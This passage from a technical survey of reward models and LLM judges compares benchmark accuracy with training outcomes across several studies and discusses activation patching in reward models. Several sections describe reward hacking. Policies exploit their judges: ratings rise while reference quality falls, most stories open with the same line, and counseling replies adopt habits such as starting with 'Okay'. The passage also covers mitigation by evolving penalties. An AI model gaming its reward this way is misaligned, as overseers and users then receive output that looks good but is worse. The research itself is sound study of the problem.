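| Mean effect of MLPs below layer 15, at the last token | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Mean effect of MLPs above layer 15, at the last token | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Layer at which the rating becomes readable | 28 | 26 |

In both models, attention around layer 13 carries information about the error to the last token, and later MLPs turn it into a rating. Training mainly reduced the influence of the early MLPs and made the rating readable two layers earlier. This suggests that training elicited an existing ability rather than teaching a new one, since most of the computation was there before the conversion.

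The comparison covers only errors that changed Llama-3-8B's rating, which happened for about 39% of the pairs. Themis, the trained judge, changed its rating for many more, so the comparison leaves out the errors that affected only Themis, where new skill would be most likely to show. Llama-3-8B also had no instruction tuning, so the earlier rating may reflect training on the answer format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates a shared evaluation core from branches that handle particular output formats, and training could change either one.

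Hybrids make it possible to run the same test on a scoring head. A researcher could put the starting model's lower layers beneath the reward model's upper layers and head, then measure pairwise accuracy at every split point. Every hybrid would use the trained head, so the starting model wouldn't need to produce a score. If accuracy stayed high with the lower 20 layers taken from the starting model, the changes that training made to those layers would not be necessary for the reward model's judgments.

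### Unnatural states and interactions between components

Every swap relies on the assumption that the model processes the altered state as it would a normal one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this assumption fails. Suppose a model's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but if the new state activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the swap may have the expected effect for the wrong reason.

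The *reward-lens* software checks for this by flagging any state more than 2 units from the average of normal states, with distances scaled by how much the states normally vary. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical normal state is about √4,096 = 64 units from the average, so a threshold of 2, which would suit a single number, would flag almost everything. Setting the threshold from the distances of unpatched states would fix this. The choice of swap also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

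Swapping one component at a time also can't establish whether its effect stays the same when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, test this by measuring a later component's effect twice, once with an earlier component in its normal state and once with it changed. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, the two measurements differed by 2.6% of the effect's typical size in the median run, so the single-component result still held. The same may not hold for reward models, where redundancy would make components depend on one another. A 32-layer model has 2,016 pairs of components, and at the speed Nadaf reports, swapping every pair together would take about 16 hours for one preference pair.

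## Whether a better benchmark score makes a better trainer

Most experiments on converting language models into reward models measure how well the resulting reward model ranks a fixed set of answers. When a reward model is used to train a policy, it has to rank answers the policy has just written, and these change as the policy learns what scores well. Several studies have tested reward models on both tasks, and the one that ranks the fixed set best is often not the best at ranking the policy's answers.

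### Training story writers with different judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges both as evaluators and as trainers. They chose creative writing, where no program can check the result. Having people rate stories throughout training would be expensive, so they built a reference judge to replace human raters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

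The reference judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning to train answer-only judges, which output just the verdict, and GRPO to train reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first. They also tried two other training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

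| Recipe | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.0% |
| STaR (fine-tuning on the judge's own successful reasoning) | 60.7% |
| Distillation (fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3-32B) | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The GRPO reward included a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but the bonus had almost no effect. It doubled the reward for every correct judgment in a group, but it also doubled the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. If three of eight judgments are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.29 whether its reward is 1 or 2. The gain from GRPO therefore came from rewarding correct judgments.

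To train a policy, the researchers used online DPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts.
2. The judge compares the two stories in both orders, and the program drops the pair if the verdicts cancel out.
3. A DPO update trains the policy on the judge's choices.
4. The updated policy writes the next batch, so the judge always sees new stories.

Every 10 steps, the researchers saved stories written for a fixed set of prompts. The reference judge compared stories from different runs and stages, and the researchers converted its verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings. A lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

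### The more accurate judges trained worse policies

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on the fixed pairs at every size, but the answer-only judges were better trainers in seven of eight settings. The table shows the difference between the two policies' highest ratings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
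| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the comparisons, and a second training run could give a different result.

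Higher accuracy also didn't mean a better trainer among versions of the same judge. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during GRPO and trained a policy with each version. The version saved after 300 steps had the highest accuracy, agreeing with the reference judge on 82.3% of the fixed pairs. It trained a worse policy than the version saved after 250 steps, which agreed on 79.2%.

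Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. They finished an average of 130 Elo points below their peak, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from the reasoning judge that trained it kept rising, from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the opposite trends indicate that the policy was exploiting its judge.

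The experiment also tested untrained judges as a baseline. Policies trained by these judges peaked at 476 with answer-only verdicts and 542 with reasoning. Training the judges raised the peaks to 961 and 803, so the answer-only judge produced the higher peak only after training.

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak score of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 versus 1,451). With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier, possibly because they began exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the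 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training.

### Does the result depend on the reference judge?

The study covers one domain and one model family. It also used supervised fine-tuning for one kind of judge and GRPO for the other, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. More seriously, the reference judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so it may score responses much as the answer-only judges do and favor the policies they trained.

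Raychev and colleagues checked this with another judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which compared 80 pairs of stories written by 4-billion-parameter policies at their highest-rated points in training. The policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). They won 17 of 40 when the judges that trained them had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when those judges had 14 billion.

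The researchers call this check inconclusive. It doesn't show which policy is better, but it is more informative about the size of the lead. If the Elo ratings predicted these comparisons, leads of 135 and 269 points would give win rates of 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins out of 80. There were only 42, so much of the lead probably reflects the reference judge's own preferences.

A policy could also get a high rating while writing repetitive stories. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by the answer-only judge began with the same line.

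Even with a perfect reference judge, accuracy on fixed pairs might not predict training results. The fixed pairs contain stories by Reddit users, but during training the judge compares two stories by the same policy, which may differ from each other in ways that the Reddit stories don't. Some errors also affect training more than others. A wrong verdict on two nearly identical stories hardly changes the policy, but repeated wrong verdicts in favor of one opening line can teach the policy to use it everywhere.

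### Best-of-N and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran a broader test with reward models that have a scoring head. For best-of-N sampling, they used the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked.

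The benchmark's Math score predicted results on math and coding tests especially well. When stronger models supplied the answers, too many of the 16 were correct for the choice among them to matter much. The correlation therefore applies to policies whose answers vary in quality.

The link was much weaker when 17 of the reward models were used to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, while the version the Tulu team had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

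| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu 3, data includes the Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu 3, Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu 3, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

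In the first group, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices among 16 answers, but they were poor trainers. The highest scorer, at 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and the policy's results. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is about −0.72. The benchmark can identify a very bad reward model, but among the other 14 in this experiment, a higher score went with a worse policy. The negative correlation comes mainly from the Llama-based models, so it would probably disappear if all the reward models matched the policy.

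The clearest comparison uses three reward models trained for one epoch on the same data, the Tulu preferences, with the same learning rate. The two built from Tulu scored 60.0 and 59.1 on the benchmark, and the policies trained with them reached 59.5 and 60.3. The one built from Llama Instruct scored 69.4, but its policy reached only 56.4. Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 share their pretraining, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. The experiment didn't include reward models from other families, because a reward model with a different tokenizer is harder to use with PPO.

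Reward models also did worse when their training prompts didn't match those used in PPO. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and reward models trained only on Skywork's preferences did worse than those whose training included the Tulu data. Malik and colleagues also tried a weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy, but the Llama-based models remained poor trainers, and the cause is still unclear. They recommend applying a top model's training recipe to one's own starting model instead of using the finished reward model.

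### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, which matter in reinforcement learning. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly.

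They measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean when answers are drawn from the policy:

V = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²]

An answer the policy almost never writes has little effect on V, even if its score is extreme. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

The example below uses invented numbers. A policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them.

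| | Probability | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Answer C | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | | 0.0002 | 0.17 |
| Initial speed of improvement | | | 0.00125 | 0.025 |

Model 1 orders all three pairs correctly. Model 2 wrongly puts C above B. The last row gives the rate at which average true quality q starts to rise when the policy has one adjustable number per answer and follows the gradient of the reward:

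speed = Σ π(y)² · (q(y) − q̄) · (r(y) − r̄)

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, and q̄ and r̄ are the averages over the policy's answers. For model 1, answers A and C each contribute 0.25² × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.000625, and answer B contributes nothing because its quality is average. For model 2, A contributes 0.021875 and C contributes 0.003125. The totals are 0.00125 for model 1 and 0.025 for model 2, so training starts out 20 times as fast with model 2, even though it is less accurate.

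The usual penalty makes the difference larger. With β = 0.1, the best possible policy under model 1 gives answer A only 30% of the time, compared with 25% before training. Under model 2, it gives answer A more than 99% of the time. In best-of-N sampling, however, model 1 is better because it always picks the best available answer, while model 2 picks C over B whenever A is missing.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V to the power −1/3, where V is also averaged over prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove, for simplified policies like the one in the example, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow even when training with one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast.

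In the example, multiplying model 1's scores by 50 would solve the problem. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. GRPO does something similar for each prompt when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This should reduce the problem, although it also magnifies meaningless score differences when the answers are equally good.

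### Variance and accuracy in practice

To test the theory, the researchers treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They trained new reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy, a version of Pythia-2.8B. They also made a compressed copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but narrowed the gaps between scores. The table shows some of these models.

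| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The last column resembles a benchmark because its answers don't come from the policy. Of the three newly trained models, the one that scores best in that column is the worst at judging the policy's own answers and has the lowest variance.

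After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which lowers the correlation with accuracy because it was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Early in training, one of the less accurate models improved true quality faster than ArmoRM itself. This advantage can disappear with longer training as the policy exploits the less accurate model's errors.

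High reward variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but true quality didn't rise accordingly. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy. If the Llama-based reward models in the PPO experiment gave Tulu's answers very similar scores, that could explain the drop with those models. Measuring their reward variance on Tulu's answers would test this without further training.

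### Using a judge's rankings as rewards

A judge that compares pairs well may also be a poor trainer because of how developers turn its verdicts into rewards. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring head and a generative reward model from the same Llama model on the same preferences. The generative model also learned from written human reasons, which the scoring head can't use. The generative model ranked answers clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used its verdict probability as the reward in GRPO.

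One cause is that verdict probabilities make poor graded scores when a judge reasons first, because they are often close to 0 or 1. The proposed remedy is to compare the policy's answers with one another and count wins:

r(x, yᵢ) = α × (number of other answers that yᵢ beats)

A second version counts wins against anchors, a fixed set of answers from a reference model. The table shows a Llama-3.1-8B policy's scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests. The policy scored 27.4 before reinforcement learning.

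| Reward | 3-billion-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Wins against the policy's other answers | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of 8 verdicts | 37.5 | 41.3 |

Every row but the first uses the same judge weights, so the judge's benchmark accuracy can't explain the differences among those rows. Changing how the reward was computed added more than switching from a scoring head to a generative model did.

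Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to ranking, but the new methods also use more comparisons. The verdict-probability method compares each answer with a single reference, which takes 8 comparisons for 8 answers. Comparing all the answers with one another takes 28, and comparing them with 8 anchors takes 64. Averaging verdict probabilities over the same comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from ranking.

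Counting wins also keeps the spread of the rewards constant when the judge ranks answers consistently, because the win counts for 8 answers are then always 0 to 7. This prevents low reward variance, but it also gives the policy as strong a signal when all 8 answers are about equally good as when they differ widely.

### Data that trains a good policy but a poor reward model

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch in preference data. They built several datasets from the same prompts, varying how they selected the two answers in each pair. They trained the supervised Tulu 3 8B on each dataset twice, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows gains in points over the model before this training.

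| How the pair is selected | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of 30 answers, according to a judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DeltaQwen always labels the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's, without using a judge. Of all the datasets, it produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity, since every pair comes from the same two models. A reward model can fit such pairs by recognizing the larger model's style, which doesn't help it compare answers from other models. A policy may still improve by learning to imitate that style.

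Across the other nine datasets, the two gains have a correlation of about 0.75. Adding DeltaQwen brings it to roughly zero. A benchmark score can therefore be a reasonable guide among similar datasets but fail badly for an unusual one. DeltaQwen's advantage came mainly from AlpacaEval 2, and the dataset did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

### Retraining on discovered exploits

If a policy exploits specific errors in a reward model, an obvious remedy is to add examples of those errors to the reward model's training data. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They worked on clinical counseling, where the policy writes the next reply to a patient. Their reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. They measured the policy's quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark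 of mental health conversations.

Training with the reward model alone raised the MindEval score to 3.69, but the score then fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a separate run, another language model reviewed samples of the policy's replies and identified 20 such habits.

The researchers used these habits to build about 15,000 new preference pairs, each with a reply that showed none of them and a reply that showed at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the test set rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy with it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy's new habits were mostly different from the old ones.

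The test set didn't reveal either reward model's weaknesses, because the set contains ordinary replies and the policy had moved toward unusual ones. Edits to the scoring head, such as BiasReducer's, may have the same limit, because they weaken only the biases a developer has listed in advance.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that they updated during training. Every five steps, the reviewing model looked for new habits, and the program subtracted 0.5 from a reply's reward for each listed habit in the reply. With the original reward model, the policy then peaked at 3.92 on MindEval and finished at 3.80. This approach requires a second model to check every reply, and it can penalize a habit only after the policy has started to develop it.

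The retraining experiment may understate how much new data can help. Each preferred reply in the new pairs also had to rank in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores, so the pairs partly trained the new model to repeat the old one's judgments. Asking psychologists to label the exploited replies would be a stronger test.
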